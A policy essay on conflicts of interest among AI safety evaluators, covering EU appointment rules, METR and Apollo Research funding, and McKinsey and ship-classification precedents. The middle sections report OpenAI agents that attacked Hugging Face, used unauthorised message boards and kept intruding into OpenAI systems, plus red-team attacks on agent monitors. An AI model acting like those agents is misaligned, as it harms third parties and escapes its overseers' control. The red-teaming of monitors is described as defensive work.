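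This right to object is likely to expose only some conflicts. OpenAI would have a strong reason to object to an expert who worked for Anthropic but much less reason to object to one who worked for OpenAI itself, even though it would know more about that contract than anyone else. Article 3 gives no similar right to rival companies, researchers or the public. The Commission therefore has to rely on the expert's declaration and its own enquiries to find the most worrying conflicts, those in which the expert works for the company being evaluated.

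Two other parts of the regulation reduce developers' influence over testers. In an official evaluation, the Commission can demand access to the source code and the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), as well as every level of access that the company's employees have. It can also require the company to switch off any logging that would record the Commission's activity, which AISI can only request.

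These powers apply to one evaluation at a time. An expert who officially evaluated a Google model in 2027 would not need Google's goodwill to get access, but might still hope Google would hire them in 2028.

### How the Commission can appoint experts

Under Article 4, the Commission normally publishes a call with criteria and chooses experts from those who apply. It can also use a call to create a standing list and pick experts from it without a further selection procedure, which saves time when a dangerous model has just come out. But an expert's clients could change after the expert joins the list, so officials would need to check them again each time they pick someone. Article 3 supports this, because its 12 months run back from the evaluation, not from the day the expert joined the list.

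The Commission can also appoint members of its scientific panel directly, or use a procurement procedure under the EU's spending rules. The procurement route could be important for the current contractors, since the AI Office hired them through a tender.

### The stricter rule for the scientific panel

The scientific panel is a group of up to 60 individual experts who advise the AI Office and can alert it to dangerous models. The European Commission appoints them for renewable two-year terms. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) bars members from being employed by a provider or having a contractual relationship with one at any time during their term.

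The ban on contracts with AI providers goes well beyond a duty to consider such contracts, but the sentence that sets it out ends with the words "which could affect their independence, impartiality and objectivity". Lawyers could read those words as explaining why the Commission bans all such contracts, or as limiting the ban to contracts that might affect a member's judgement. The second reading is more practical. The ban covers providers of any AI system, not only the frontier developers, and a paid chatbot subscription is a contract with its provider. It would be absurd to disqualify an expert for that. But under the second reading, someone has to decide which contracts could affect independence, which brings back much of the discretion that the ban seemed to remove.

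The panel rule is also weaker than the 2026 regulation in that it has no look-back period. An expert could finish a project for Meta on a Friday and join the panel the following Monday without breaking the ban. They would still have to declare the project if it could reasonably appear to compromise them, and the Commission could decline to appoint them.

A second gap in the ban concerns people who work for evaluation contractors. Panel members serve in a personal capacity, and a biologist on SecureBio's staff may have no contract with OpenAI herself, because OpenAI's contract is with her employer. If officials applied the ban literally, she could join the panel while SecureBio tested OpenAI's next model. Her declaration of interest should reveal her employer's work for OpenAI, and the panel's secretariat has to identify and manage possible conflicts.

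Panel members face more public scrutiny than outside experts because the secretariat must publish their names, CVs and declarations of interest on a Commission website. Outside experts must make a similar declaration before an evaluation, but Articles 3 and 4 of the 2026 regulation do not require the Commission to publish it. A journalist might therefore be unable to look up the interests of a firm whose test led to a fine, even though those of a panel member who only gave advice are public.

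If the Commission appoints a panel member to evaluate a model, it must check whether the appointment would affect that person's current work on the panel. If it would, another member takes over that work.

### A test in June and an evaluation in November

Suppose a developer pays a testing firm to assess its new model between 1 and 30 June 2027, and the firm reports that the model gives novices little help with biological weapons. In the autumn, the Commission begins to doubt this finding. It plans an official evaluation to start on 15 November and considers appointing the same firm.

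The look-back period runs from 15 November 2026 to 15 November 2027, so it covers the June contract. The Commission has to take the contract into account and the firm has to disclose it if it might reasonably appear to compromise the firm's independence, which it surely would. The Commission could still appoint the firm. It might argue that nobody else knows the model as well, or that the firm could start quickly. The payment counts against the appointment, and so does the fact that the firm would be checking its own conclusion. If it now found the model dangerous, it would have to admit that its June report was wrong. The 2026 regulation does not list this problem separately, but a careful official could consider it as part of the June contract.

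Changing the facts slightly produces different results:

- If the June work had been for a rival developer, the Commission would still have to consider it.
- If the developer had paid nothing but had made the firm sign a non-disclosure agreement, there would still be a contract. On a plain reading it counts, because Article 3 refers to contractual relationships and not to payment.
- If the test had taken place in June 2026, it would fall outside the 12 months. The Commission could consider it but would not have to.
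- If the developer also licensed the firm's tests under a contract that was still running in November, the tie would be a current one. The firm would find it much harder to show that it was independent throughout the appointment.

Delay could also put the contract outside the required period. If legal arguments pushed the evaluation back from November 2027 to July 2028, the June contract would be more than 12 months old, but the firm would have the same interest in defending its June report.

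The prospect of future work from a developer may tempt a firm more than work it has already done. Article 3 contains no waiting period, so it would not prevent a firm that finished the official evaluation in January 2028 from accepting a large contract from the developer in February. If the two had discussed the contract in December, the firm would arguably have stopped being independent during its appointment, but the Commission might never find out.

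Under the regulation, a developer facing Commission proceedings can hire outside lawyers and technical experts to read the confidential case file. If one of them takes a job with that developer or one of its competitors within three years of the end of the investigation, both that person and the developer must promptly tell the Commission. The rule doesn't ban such jobs, and it exists mainly to protect other companies' secrets. Article 3 places no similar reporting duty on the people who tested the model, who may know just as much about those secrets, although their duty of confidentiality remains.

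### Contractors who write the tests

The look-back rule applies when the Commission appoints an expert "to carry out evaluations on its behalf". Much of the work in the tender does not fit that description. A contractor might write a risk model, suggest a threshold and build a test that AI Office staff then run. No outside expert would have carried out the evaluation, so on a plain reading Article 3 would not require the Commission to consider the contractor's work for developers.

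Other parts of the tender fit the independence rule better. The AI Office can order complex evaluations from its contractors, and FAR.AI's announcement mentions assessments of frontier models. If the Commission used its legal powers to get access to a model and had FAR.AI test it, FAR.AI would be evaluating the model for the Commission. Officials would have good reason to treat the tender as the procurement procedure that Article 4 allows, and to apply the look-back rule before FAR.AI started testing.

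The tender notice refers to both general monitoring of developers and formal evaluations, so the same contractor could do similar tests under either heading. Only formal evaluations clearly require a check of the contractor's contracts with developers. If FAR.AI tested a model that anyone can use, through an ordinary paid account, the Commission would not need its power to demand access and could describe the work as monitoring.

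Even if the rule applied to FAR.AI, it might not apply to everyone working with it. Article 3 refers to "the expert" and does not mention subcontractors. The Commission could sensibly treat FAR.AI's partners as part of FAR.AI's shared personnel or resources. Otherwise FAR.AI could declare no conflicts of interest while a partner with several developer clients did the biological part of the test.

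As with SecureBio's work for CAISI, there is a reasonable argument for treating question writers more leniently than testers, since AI Office staff can review the questions. But the consortium also helps the AI Office set the thresholds for weapons risks. If a threshold were too high, even a fully independent tester would report that the model had not crossed it. The developer's right to object under Article 3 would not help, because it covers only the expert appointed to evaluate the model. OpenAI could object to SecureBio running an official test of its model, but not to SecureBio having written the questions.

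## How METR and Apollo Research are paid

The EU's look-back rule counts a tester's contracts with developers, but developers can also support a tester without paying it. METR and Apollo Research, both early partners of the UK Taskforce, test unreleased models for the leading American developers. METR, which studies how far AI agents can act without human control, refuses developers' money. Apollo, which looks for models that deceive people, asks developers for the market price and became a for-profit company in January 2026. METR is more financially independent of developers, but both organisations depend on them for access to their models.

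### METR's donors and free tokens

METR is funded by donations. Its first large grant came through The Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED. METR also lists as donors the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, several pooled funds, and individuals, including people from the trading firm Jane Street. The list gives no amounts, so a reader can't tell how much METR would lose if any one donor left.

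METR has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations from people who work at frontier AI companies or from anyone acting at their direction. It used to be less strict. METR's founder, Barnes, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that METR was open to donations from individual lab employees as long as the donors were not senior decision-makers and such donations made up less than half of its funding. Under that rule, METR could have drawn 40% of its income from people whose pay depended on the companies it was testing, though nothing suggests that it came close. The current ban does not mention former employees, who may still own shares.

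METR also receives money from two public bodies. It lists the UK AI Security Institute as a donor and says it partners with the institute, but doesn't explain whether the money and the partnership are connected. A small part of METR's income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office on how to assess the risk of losing control of AI systems. This contract may or may not be part of the loss-of-control lot in the Commission's tender.

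METR therefore helps a regulator decide how to test companies while also testing those companies' models under agreements with them. To limit leaks between such projects, METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) sorts information about non-public access, relationships with labs, policy work and funding into six levels. At the strictest level, only the researchers on a project know which developer's model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename. But METR lists only about 25 technical staff, so the person best qualified to advise the AI Office may already know about several unreleased models.

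METR also receives free tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes, which developers normally charge for. It uses a "significant" number for evaluations, research and engineering. According to Barnes, several labs provided free access for research even when METR was not evaluating anything for them. Without that access, METR would have to pay for the research from donations or do less of it. METR has not published the total value of the tokens, but it estimated the value of those it used in one investigation in the summer of 2026.

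### The terms of the Hugging Face investigation

On 29 July 2026, eight days after disclosing that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI agreed to let outsiders investigate. METR sent two staff members, and the third investigator was the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another early partner of the Taskforce. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms of the investigation in more detail than most contractors do.

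OpenAI paid no fee but provided free credits for its own model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The investigators estimated that they used about $400,000 worth over six days, more than CAISI's only known order to SecureBio. METR could not have spent the credits on anything else. If the estimate reflects what customers pay, the credits cost OpenAI less than that to provide.

The credits also affected how the team worked. The investigators had far more material than they could read, so they relied heavily on Sol to analyse it, although Sol was one of the models that took part in the attack. They found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose records it was reviewing, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. With cash, they could have paid for analysis by a rival's model if OpenAI had let them share its records, but it is unclear whether OpenAI would have agreed.

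OpenAI also chose the dates. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the team could look only at 7 to 13 July. The formal period began on 26 June, but almost all the data came from that week in July. The scope excluded the agents' use of unauthorised message boards in training, which had been going on since May, and their continued intrusion into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

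The team agreed to answer seven questions. Six were close to ones METR had suggested in an earlier post. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the hacking test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The question was fair, but a "yes" would shift some of the blame to the people who designed the test. The agreement ruled out other questions METR had raised, including whether the attack was part of a broader pattern.

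METR had also described the access a thorough investigation would need, and The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* summarised its description. The investigators got some of that access.

| Access METR wanted | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the internal model behind about 95% of the agents, which OpenAI said its own researchers could not use either |
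| Complete records of the incident | About 1,300 transcripts, most of them missing small parts |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine OpenAI researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar incidents | None, because the origins of the behaviour in training were out of scope |

OpenAI gave the investigators more access than the original agreement required. It had planned to host them for two days, but it invited them back twice after they pointed out problems with the data, and it supplied a much larger set of transcripts for the final visit. The investigators wrote that this substantially deepened their understanding.

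OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, except a general description of its scope and terms. The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They stated at the top of the public report that OpenAI had made no other redactions important to their conclusions, except where noted. They also changed some of the emphasis and tone after hearing OpenAI's comments.

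A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* argued that the report could not be called independent at all because OpenAI had editorial control. The commenter thought the investigators had done a great job, but wrote that their future access and free tokens depended entirely on OpenAI's goodwill. Another commenter considered the report much better than having only OpenAI's own account. Both are right, because the report contains embarrassing findings, including that about 700 agents had joined the attack, but OpenAI's limits on its scope kept the team away from the questions about training and safeguards that matter most for judging the company.

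### Why refusing fees is not enough

No developer can threaten to stop paying METR's salaries, but METR's staff know that any developer can refuse them access for its next evaluation.

The Hugging Face investigators wrote in a footnote that METR relied on strong working relationships with companies, and that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. They said this affected their judgement calls while drafting, editing and agreeing redactions, though they stood by their substantive conclusions. Few testers admit to this kind of pressure, but readers can't tell which passages it changed.

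A similar concern shaped METR's largest project of 2026, an assessment of the risk that AI agents inside developers could start operating without permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that METR offered participants a "silent exit option", which presumably let a company withdraw without METR disclosing it. METR probably needed this to persuade four competitors to take part, but it prevents readers from knowing whether a fifth company joined and then left because it disliked what METR was finding.

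METR kept more control over that report than over the Hugging Face one. It sent the companies a draft a week before publication to notify them, not to seek approval, and made only minor edits in response. It had already redacted some interesting supporting details, which it did not consider important enough to mention in its summary statement.

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that companies share private models voluntarily and, "as a result, you have to stay on their good side." Some testers told Axios that they now had days instead of weeks to study a model before release. They often had to share one connection with other testers and quickly reached its usage limit. Chan attributed these problems to the voluntary arrangement. A developer that wanted a weaker test could get one by offering less time, without threatening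 anyone.

Much of METR's work depends on companies' permission. Its *Featured Research* page marks 19 of 22 risk assessments as partnerships with companies. The three done without company involvement covered Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen, which anyone can download and run, so METR could test them for as long as it could afford to and publish what it liked. It can't do that with an unreleased OpenAI model, however strict its funding rules are.

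*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), which examines AI projects in Africa, defines a team's independence as "partial" if it controls the design and publication of its tests but relies on infrastructure that someone else can withdraw. Independence is "high" if the team is limited only by its resources. On this scale, METR's DeepSeek tests would rank as high and most of its other work as partial at best. The Hugging Face report might rank below partial, because OpenAI could edit what METR published.

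*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about developers in general. It argues that a company controls the terms of an outside test whether it volunteers for the test or pays for it. The researchers work at organisations that promote or carry out independent evaluation, so they have an interest in stronger rules for it, but METR's experience supports their argument.

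Developers can also choose other testers. According to Kalkar and colleagues, Anthropic has partnered with Accenture, the consulting group that now owns Faculty, to set up a full evaluation service. METR's reputation makes it hard to replace and gives it some bargaining power, because a favourable report from a tester that takes no fees is worth more to a developer than one from a paid consultant. Its agreement to investigate Anthropic's incidents shows that a tester can get written terms of access without charging for its work.

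### Apollo's fees, investors and products

Unlike METR, Apollo Research generally asks clients for fair market value. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should be paid fairly, as they are in older industries, until a better mechanism exists. Apollo refuses work whose payment depends on the result, and takes no other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate.

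There is a good case for charging for evaluations. Barnes wrote that METR had to compete with labs for staff and that its fundraising limited its hiring. A tester that charges for its work can instead grow with demand. Donors may also have their own views about which risks deserve attention. But Apollo does not publish its fees or the share of its income that comes from each developer. If OpenAI provided half of Apollo's income, refusing pay that depends on results would do little to reduce Apollo's fear of losing OpenAI as a client.

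Apollo has several large clients. Its *About Apollo* page claims that it ran evaluations for all major labs in 2025. Foresight Institute's *Marius Hobbhahn*, a biography of Apollo's chief executive, names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among the companies Apollo works with. It also lists seven OpenAI and Anthropic models whose system cards include Apollo's tests.

Apollo began under a fiscal sponsor, a charity that lends its legal status to a project without its own. Apollo Research (2026) announced in January that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that commits to a public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests. The company bought Apollo's intellectual property from the nonprofit at a price based on an outside valuation. The venture firm 50Y led its first investment round, which also included Juniper Ventures, Macroscopic Ventures and the entrepreneur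 Bryan Johnson. The announcement did not give the amount raised.

These investors may expect Apollo to grow, and frontier developers are among its most obvious customers. Apollo has reserved two board seats for directors who are independent of the company and its funders and are allowed to put its mission first. Only one of these seats exists so far, because the board has three seats and the second independent seat would be the sixth. The independent director can argue against a profitable but compromising contract, but the other two directors could outvote them.

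Apollo Research has also started building products. Its monitoring tool, Watcher, lets a company's security team track and control the AI agents that write the company's code. Apollo's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) describes a monitoring team with separate research and product groups that use each other's work. No frontier developer has publicly been named as a Watcher customer, although Apollo said it would prioritize companies at the frontier of building or using agents.

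Selling Watcher could bias Apollo in the opposite direction from its evaluation fees. The more dangerous Apollo's research makes coding agents look, the easier it should be to sell a tool that watches them. A developer that disliked Apollo's findings could point to this, even if the findings were sound. Apollo was warning about deceptive models before it had anything to sell, which makes the criticism less convincing but doesn't rule out bias in future reports.

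Apollo has also helped developers improve their own monitoring systems. According to its *From Research to Product* page, Apollo ran a pilot with Anthropic and then, in September 2026, attacked the automatic review system of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It is now working with OpenAI to fix the weaknesses it found. If Apollo later judged whether OpenAI could catch a misbehaving agent, it would partly be judging its own repairs. Apollo has not said whether it charged for the pilots.

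Little is known about Apollo's work for the UK government. Apollo says it shared policy recommendations with the Taskforce in 2023 and presented at that year's AI Safety Summit. It also advises governments on the risk of losing control of AI. There appears to be no public record of what AISI paid Apollo, if anything, or of any conditions on Apollo's work for other clients. METR, by contrast, names AISI as a donor but doesn't publish the amount.

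### Who pays for the tests in system cards

METR and Apollo are two of the outside evaluators whose work appears in developers' safety reports. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a 2026 study, traced every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations it mapped, 68% were developers' tests of their own models. The remaining 166 or so average about two per card.

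By number of evaluations, most of the published evidence about dangerous abilities still comes from the companies selling the models. The count doesn't measure how much each evaluation mattered. A set of multiple-choice questions that runs in an afternoon counts the same as weeks of expert work, so outside evaluators' share could be larger or smaller if measured by effort.

Multiple developers used the same outside evaluators. This is consistent with Irregular having four clients and Apollo working for both OpenAI and Anthropic, and it carries the same risk that one evaluator's mistakes could affect the testing of several developers' models. Some developers had funded the evaluators that helped test their models.

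Funding came from a small set of recurring philanthropic, corporate and government sources. Some overlap is inevitable in a field this small, but the study found that funding was significantly more concentrated than chance alone would produce. This may only reflect how few funders understand AI testing well enough to pay for it, and it doesn't show that anyone influenced a result. But a shared donor can influence which risks evaluators study, even if it never comments on a finding.

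Open Philanthropy, which later renamed itself Coefficient Giving, funded two of the evaluators discussed here. Its *Apollo Research — Startup Funding* grant helped Apollo get started, and it also gave SecureBio a multi-year grant. AISI tests models itself, buys tests from contractors and gives money to METR, so if AISI and METR reached the same conclusion about a model, their findings would not be entirely independent.

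The study could cover only what evaluators and funders disclose. Apollo states in its policy that it charges developers, and METR names many of its donors on its website, but neither gives amounts. Whether METR has developer funding also depends on how its tokens are classified, because several developers support it with computing but none gives it money.

### Staff and shares

Testers also have personal ties to developers. Barnes said that METR needed staff who could follow complex arguments about how companies train their models, and that such people might otherwise work at the labs. Some of METR's researchers could therefore expect good offers from the companies they assess. They may want to impress a future employer or stay on good terms with one, and METR's rules on donations can't remove that incentive.

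Apollo bars anyone with a financial interest in an organisation from working on its evaluation. The rule matters because people who leave a developer often keep shares in it. It covers individuals, but Apollo's board and investors can also influence the company. Apollo's first independent director, Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly worked at OpenAI. The company's announcement did not mention whether he still had a financial interest there, or whether any of Apollo's investors owned part of an AI developer. Kokotajlo has publicly criticised OpenAI, so a bias in its favour seems unlikely, but some might worry that he is biased against it.

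METR promises to reduce conflicts where possible and to disclose any that remain in its reports on companies. Its Hugging Face report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, disclosed the free credits and the team's concern about relationships with developers. The report also shows how closely the outside testers are connected. The version on Redwood's website gives Ryan Greenblatt's title as Redwood's chief scientist, and METR's copy adds that he was contracting with METR. METR now lists him among its technical staff. The same three people did the work together, so the two organisations' names on the report do not mean that one checked the other.

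Testers may soon spend much more time inside the companies they test. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed independent evaluators with privileges like those of employees, and Apollo Research argued that outside testing would not be meaningful without such access. One METR researcher had already spent weeks inside Anthropic trying to defeat the software that monitors its AI agents, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). Working alongside a company's staff should make testers harder to mislead, but it also gives them colleagues there and perhaps a job offer. Neither Apollo's published norms nor METR's public summary of its policy mentions a waiting period before an evaluator can join a developer they have tested.

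## McKinsey and ship classification societies as earlier cases

Governments shared contractors with the industries they regulate long before AI testing began. Some of those arrangements went wrong, and the resulting investigations and court cases left fuller records than exist for any AI tester. The consulting firm McKinsey advised the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, while advising Purdue Pharma, the maker of the opioid painkiller OxyContin. Ship classification societies inspect ships on behalf of governments, and the shipowners pay for the inspections.

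### McKinsey's two clients

The FDA paid McKinsey more than $140 million between 2008 and early 2022, and the firm worked on 76 contracts for the agency. McKinsey also did at least 75 projects for Purdue and its affiliates between 2004 and 2019. *The Firm and the FDA* (2022), a report by Democratic staff of the House Committee on Oversight and Reform, used McKinsey's own staffing lists to show that some of the same people worked for both clients.

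The staff found at least 22 consultants who had worked for both the FDA and opioid manufacturers. This count includes some who did the two jobs years apart and others who helped with Purdue projects without being officially assigned to them. The true total could be higher, because McKinsey supplied staffing lists for only 37 of its FDA contracts and withheld some information about its other drug-company clients.

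Each of those 37 contracts had at least one consultant who also worked for Purdue, but a few senior partners account for much of the overlap. Navjot Singh worked on 35 of them. He never had an official role on a Purdue project, though emails show him helping colleagues who did. Jeff Smith worked on 28 of the contracts and on at least eight Purdue projects between 2009 and 2017.

McKinsey's work for the FDA and Purdue also overlapped in subject. In 2011 McKinsey had a $1.8 million contract to advise the FDA office that monitors the safety of drugs already on sale. Four of the nine consultants on the contract were also working for Purdue. The office was helping to impose safety plans on opioid makers. In 2009, a McKinsey team that included one of the nine had suggested that Purdue "defend against strict treatment by the FDA" over those plans. Two of the nine, including Smith, were also preparing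 Purdue for a meeting with the FDA about trials of OxyContin in children.

In December 2017, Smith started work on a plan to restructure Purdue. Two days later, he began leading a $2.7 million project to modernise the FDA office that reviews new medicines, to which Purdue would soon submit a drug.

None of this proves that the FDA treated opioids more gently because of McKinsey. Bob Sternfels, the firm's managing partner, testified that it had never served both clients on opioid-related matters, according to the House Committee on Oversight and Reform's *McKinsey & Company's Conduct and Conflicts* (2022). He said the FDA work concerned organisation, processes and technology. In the Justice Department's *Agreed Statement of Facts*, which McKinsey signed in 2024, the government accepted that the projects had generally not dealt with specific companies or products. This defence is reasonable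 but incomplete, because how a safety office is organised affects how closely it watches every drug, including Purdue's.

An AI contractor could rarely use the same defence. SecureBio tests models for OpenAI and writes biological tests for the US government, and both jobs concern the dangers of particular products. If the government then asked SecureBio to judge an OpenAI model, the conflict would be more direct than any in McKinsey's FDA contracts.

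### What McKinsey disclosed

One McKinsey contract, which covered ten of the 37 FDA projects, required the firm to warrant that it knew of no organizational conflict of interest and to report immediately anything that might make a reasonably prudent person question its impartiality. The FDA could find no such report. Agency officials told senators that they had learned about McKinsey's opioid clients from the media in early 2021, after the firm's known work for Purdue had ended.

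A McKinsey spokesperson told ABC News that there had been no conflict of interest and therefore no duty to disclose one, according to Good Morning America. He added that the firm's proposals had often mentioned its experience in the pharmaceutical industry. The committee's staff found those mentions too vague to be useful. A 2019 proposal credited Smith with helping a drug company develop opioids that were harder to abuse, but did not name the company or mention his projects for Purdue.

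The FDA had let McKinsey decide whether it had a conflict of interest, and McKinsey decided that it didn't. McKinsey's written policy set a stricter test: whether a reasonable person who knew the relevant facts would question the firm's impartiality. But the policy also limited disclosures to the minimum "absolutely necessary", and McKinsey did not publish its client list, so outsiders lacked the facts needed to apply the test.

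The FDA could have found out more on its own. At a Senate hearing in April 2022, Senator Maggie Hassan said it was hard to believe that nobody at the agency had noticed the press coverage between 2019 and 2021. The FDA announced that it had stopped giving McKinsey new contracts while investigations continued. It also defended relying on contractors to report their own conflicts of interest, and three times rejected suggestions that it change its rules, according to Hassan's office.

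A government that hires AI testers now has more public information about their other clients, because OpenAI's safety reports name SecureBio and Apollo Research and the four developers have confirmed their work with Irregular. When AISI hired Irregular, then called Pattern Labs, in 2024, the company's clients were not public, so AISI would have had to ask who they were, as the FDA should have asked McKinsey.

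Subcontracting made McKinsey's role harder to see. In 2016 the FDA gave a contract to MITRE, a nonprofit that runs government research centres, and MITRE subcontracted about $1.2 million of the work to McKinsey. Four of the six McKinsey consultants on the job had worked on Purdue matters or were doing so at the time. The work included consulting private companies about gaps in clinical evidence, and McKinsey was advising some of those companies. If the FDA had checked only MITRE's clients, it would have missed these ties. The European Commission could miss similar ties in its weapons-risk consortium if it checks only the lead contractor's clients.

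### The promise to keep staff apart

McKinsey made its most specific promise about conflicts when it was seeking work on Sentinel, the FDA's system for detecting safety problems in medicines after approval. In March 2014 it told the agency that it served clients with conflicting interests and protected their confidential information. It also promised to keep consultants who had worked for the FDA off any "competitively sensitive project" for a period afterwards, typically two years. The firm itself could still work for both sides at the same time.

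The Justice Department's account shows how that worked out.

| Date | Client | Event |
|---|---|---|
| June 2014 | FDA | McKinsey wins its first Sentinel contract |
| February 2015 | FDA | It delivers an interim assessment, which the FDA publishes in September |
| December 2015 | Purdue | Consultants, including a leader of the Sentinel work, discuss a possible new drug that Sentinel would monitor |
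| May 2016 | Purdue | Consultants discuss using a colleague's knowledge of Sentinel in a sales pitch |
| September 2017 | FDA | McKinsey delivers its final assessment |
| January 2018 | Purdue | A leader of the Sentinel work spends one full day and part of the next at Purdue's headquarters, advising on cost cuts |
| February 2018 | Purdue | Consultants, including a leader of the Sentinel work, discuss another proposal for a new drug |

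Less than four months after the final assessment in September 2017, one of the project's leaders was at Purdue, doing work that included savings in regulatory compliance. A two-year gap would have lasted until September 2019. McKinsey admits these facts and that it did not tell the FDA about the overlap.

However, McKinsey denies breaking its promise, on the grounds that the Purdue projects were not "competitively sensitive". The agreed facts do not define the term. In ordinary consulting it would probably cover work for a client's competitors. A regulator has no competitors, so on that reading the promise would have given the FDA almost no protection.

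The government alleged that McKinsey had knowingly misled the FDA by putting "one or more" consultants on both Sentinel and Purdue projects at around the same time. The Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* records this as an allegation, and McKinsey settled without admitting liability. Brian Boynton, who led the department's civil division, said the conduct had made the firm's claims for payment false. (Boynton, in *Principal Deputy Assistant Attorney General Brian Boynton Delivers Remarks Announcing the Resolution*, also set out the wider opioid allegations.)

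McKinsey agreed to pay just over $323 million in the civil settlement, which the Justice Department announced as part of a $650 million resolution. The civil payment also covers the allegation that McKinsey's marketing advice led public health programmes to pay for unnecessary OxyContin prescriptions. The agreement does not divide the sum between that allegation and the one about misleading the FDA. The Justice Department put the Sentinel invoices at $5.09 million, and the committee's staff put them at $3.91 million.

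The allegation about the FDA was much narrower than the committee's report. It concerned one group of contracts and one promise, and left out the 2011 work on drug safety and the 2017 work on new medicines. One likely reason is that the Sentinel promise was specific enough for lawyers to check against the staffing records. An AI institute that wants an enforceable firewall would do better to name the staff, clients and dates it covers than to rely on a phrase the contractor can interpret later.

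### What the firewall left out

Staff who know one client's secrets can be useful to another client without revealing them. In May 2016, a McKinsey partner suggested that a colleague tell Purdue about Sentinel because it would be "v useful for them in opioids". A draft presentation for Purdue included slides about McKinsey's Sentinel work, with the FDA's logo. Later drafts left out these slides, and it is unclear whether Purdue saw them.

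Sternfels told the committee that the FDA had published the material more than eight months earlier. The FDA published the interim assessment in September 2015, which is consistent with his account. McKinsey may therefore have leaked nothing, but it was still selling its familiarity with the agency. In 2014 a partner had told Purdue's chief executive that the firm's strength came from "who we know and what we know". An AI tester could sell similar familiarity, because a developer would value a consultant's sense of what worries AISI even if the consultant never disclosed a test question.

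McKinsey's promise also covered only consultants who had worked for the FDA. In 2018 the firm prepared a memo on the opioid crisis for the incoming health secretary, Alex Azar, whose department includes the FDA. A consultant who had helped plan Purdue's sales campaign suggested emphasising the "important societal benefit" of opioids. The promise could not have prevented this, because it did not restrict consultants moving from Purdue projects to government work. To close the same gap, an AI contractor would need a rule that also kept staff who had recently advised OpenAI from drafting thresholds for a government.

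McKinsey had other barriers on paper. Sternfels described a separate legal entity for US government work, with its own offices and technology. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar at George Washington University, testified that a strong-looking policy is "virtually meaningless if ignored". She said that an occasional breach does not show that a compliance programme has failed, but that systematic disregard by senior leaders is strong evidence of a weak culture.

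Several of the McKinsey consultants who moved between the clients were senior partners, who also had to win business. McKinsey, which now has more than 38,000 employees, could have found other people for the FDA work. Irregular has about 50 employees. If only the same few specialists can do both a government's work and a developer's, a contractor can't separate its teams without hiring or turning work down.

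The FDA also had no way to check the firewall while it was in place. Most of what is known comes from emails and staffing lists that investigators obtained years later, and by then a senior partner had deleted Purdue files from his laptop. McKinsey dismissed him in 2021. The firm's settlement with state attorneys general requires it to keep staff emails and instant messages for five years and to disclose conflicts in writing when it seeks work from a state, county or city. An AI institute could ask for both commitments when it signs a contract.

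### Private inspectors with public powers

The country where a ship is registered, known as its flag state, must ensure that the ship meets international safety and pollution rules. A flag state may have thousands of ships that rarely visit its ports, so it authorises classification societies, such as Lloyd's Register, Italy's RINA and the American Bureau of Shipping, to do much of the inspecting. These private organisations write technical standards for hulls and machinery and check ships against them. Shipowners usually need their approval anyway, because insurers ask for it.

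A classification society often checks a ship against the society's own standards and also issues official certificates for the flag state. The shipowner chooses a society from those the flag state accepts and pays it. An AI developer that pays an outside tester has a similar relationship with it, except that the tester's report doesn't carry a government's authority.

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, explained in its 2001 circular *Communication of Information on the Authorization of Recognized Organizations (ROs)* that the main safety and pollution treaties expressly let a flag state entrust inspections to a "recognized organization". The flag state must tell the IMO which responsibilities it has handed over. Most recognized organizations are classification societies, according to *A Study on the Oversight Scheme over Recognized Organizations*, a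 master's dissertation.

The Maritime Labour Convention, which covers seafarers' living and working conditions, lets a flag state authorise others to inspect and certify ships, but the state must "remain fully responsible" for the result. The Paris MoU, an agreement between port authorities in Europe and Canada, quotes that rule in its guidance. If states ever certified their AI developers to one another, a similar rule would stop a government from blaming a faulty certificate on its contractor.

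In 2013 the IMO adopted its *Code for Recognized Organizations (RO Code)*, which replaced two older resolutions and sets requirements for independence, impartiality, integrity, competence and responsibility. According to IMO's *Recognized Organizations*, flag states also need staff who know both the state's rules and the classification society's, and who are available to oversee the society's work. This is hard for a small registry that delegated inspections because it had few experts of its own. The UK's AI team had the same difficulty in 2023.

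People in shipping know that owners pay the classification societies, so this conflict of interest is not hidden the way McKinsey's was. Disclosure therefore can't remove the remaining danger, which is that a society will be lenient with an owner who could move the ship to another society.

### The EU's rules after two oil spills

In December 1999 the tanker Erika broke apart off Brittany and spilled roughly 20,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil. It flew Malta's flag and had certificates from the classification society RINA, which had taken over from Bureau Veritas the year before. In November 2002 the tanker Prestige sank off north-west Spain and spilled about three times as much. It flew the Bahamas' flag, and the American Bureau of Shipping had approved it. Both ships were more than 20 years old and held valid certificates when they sank.

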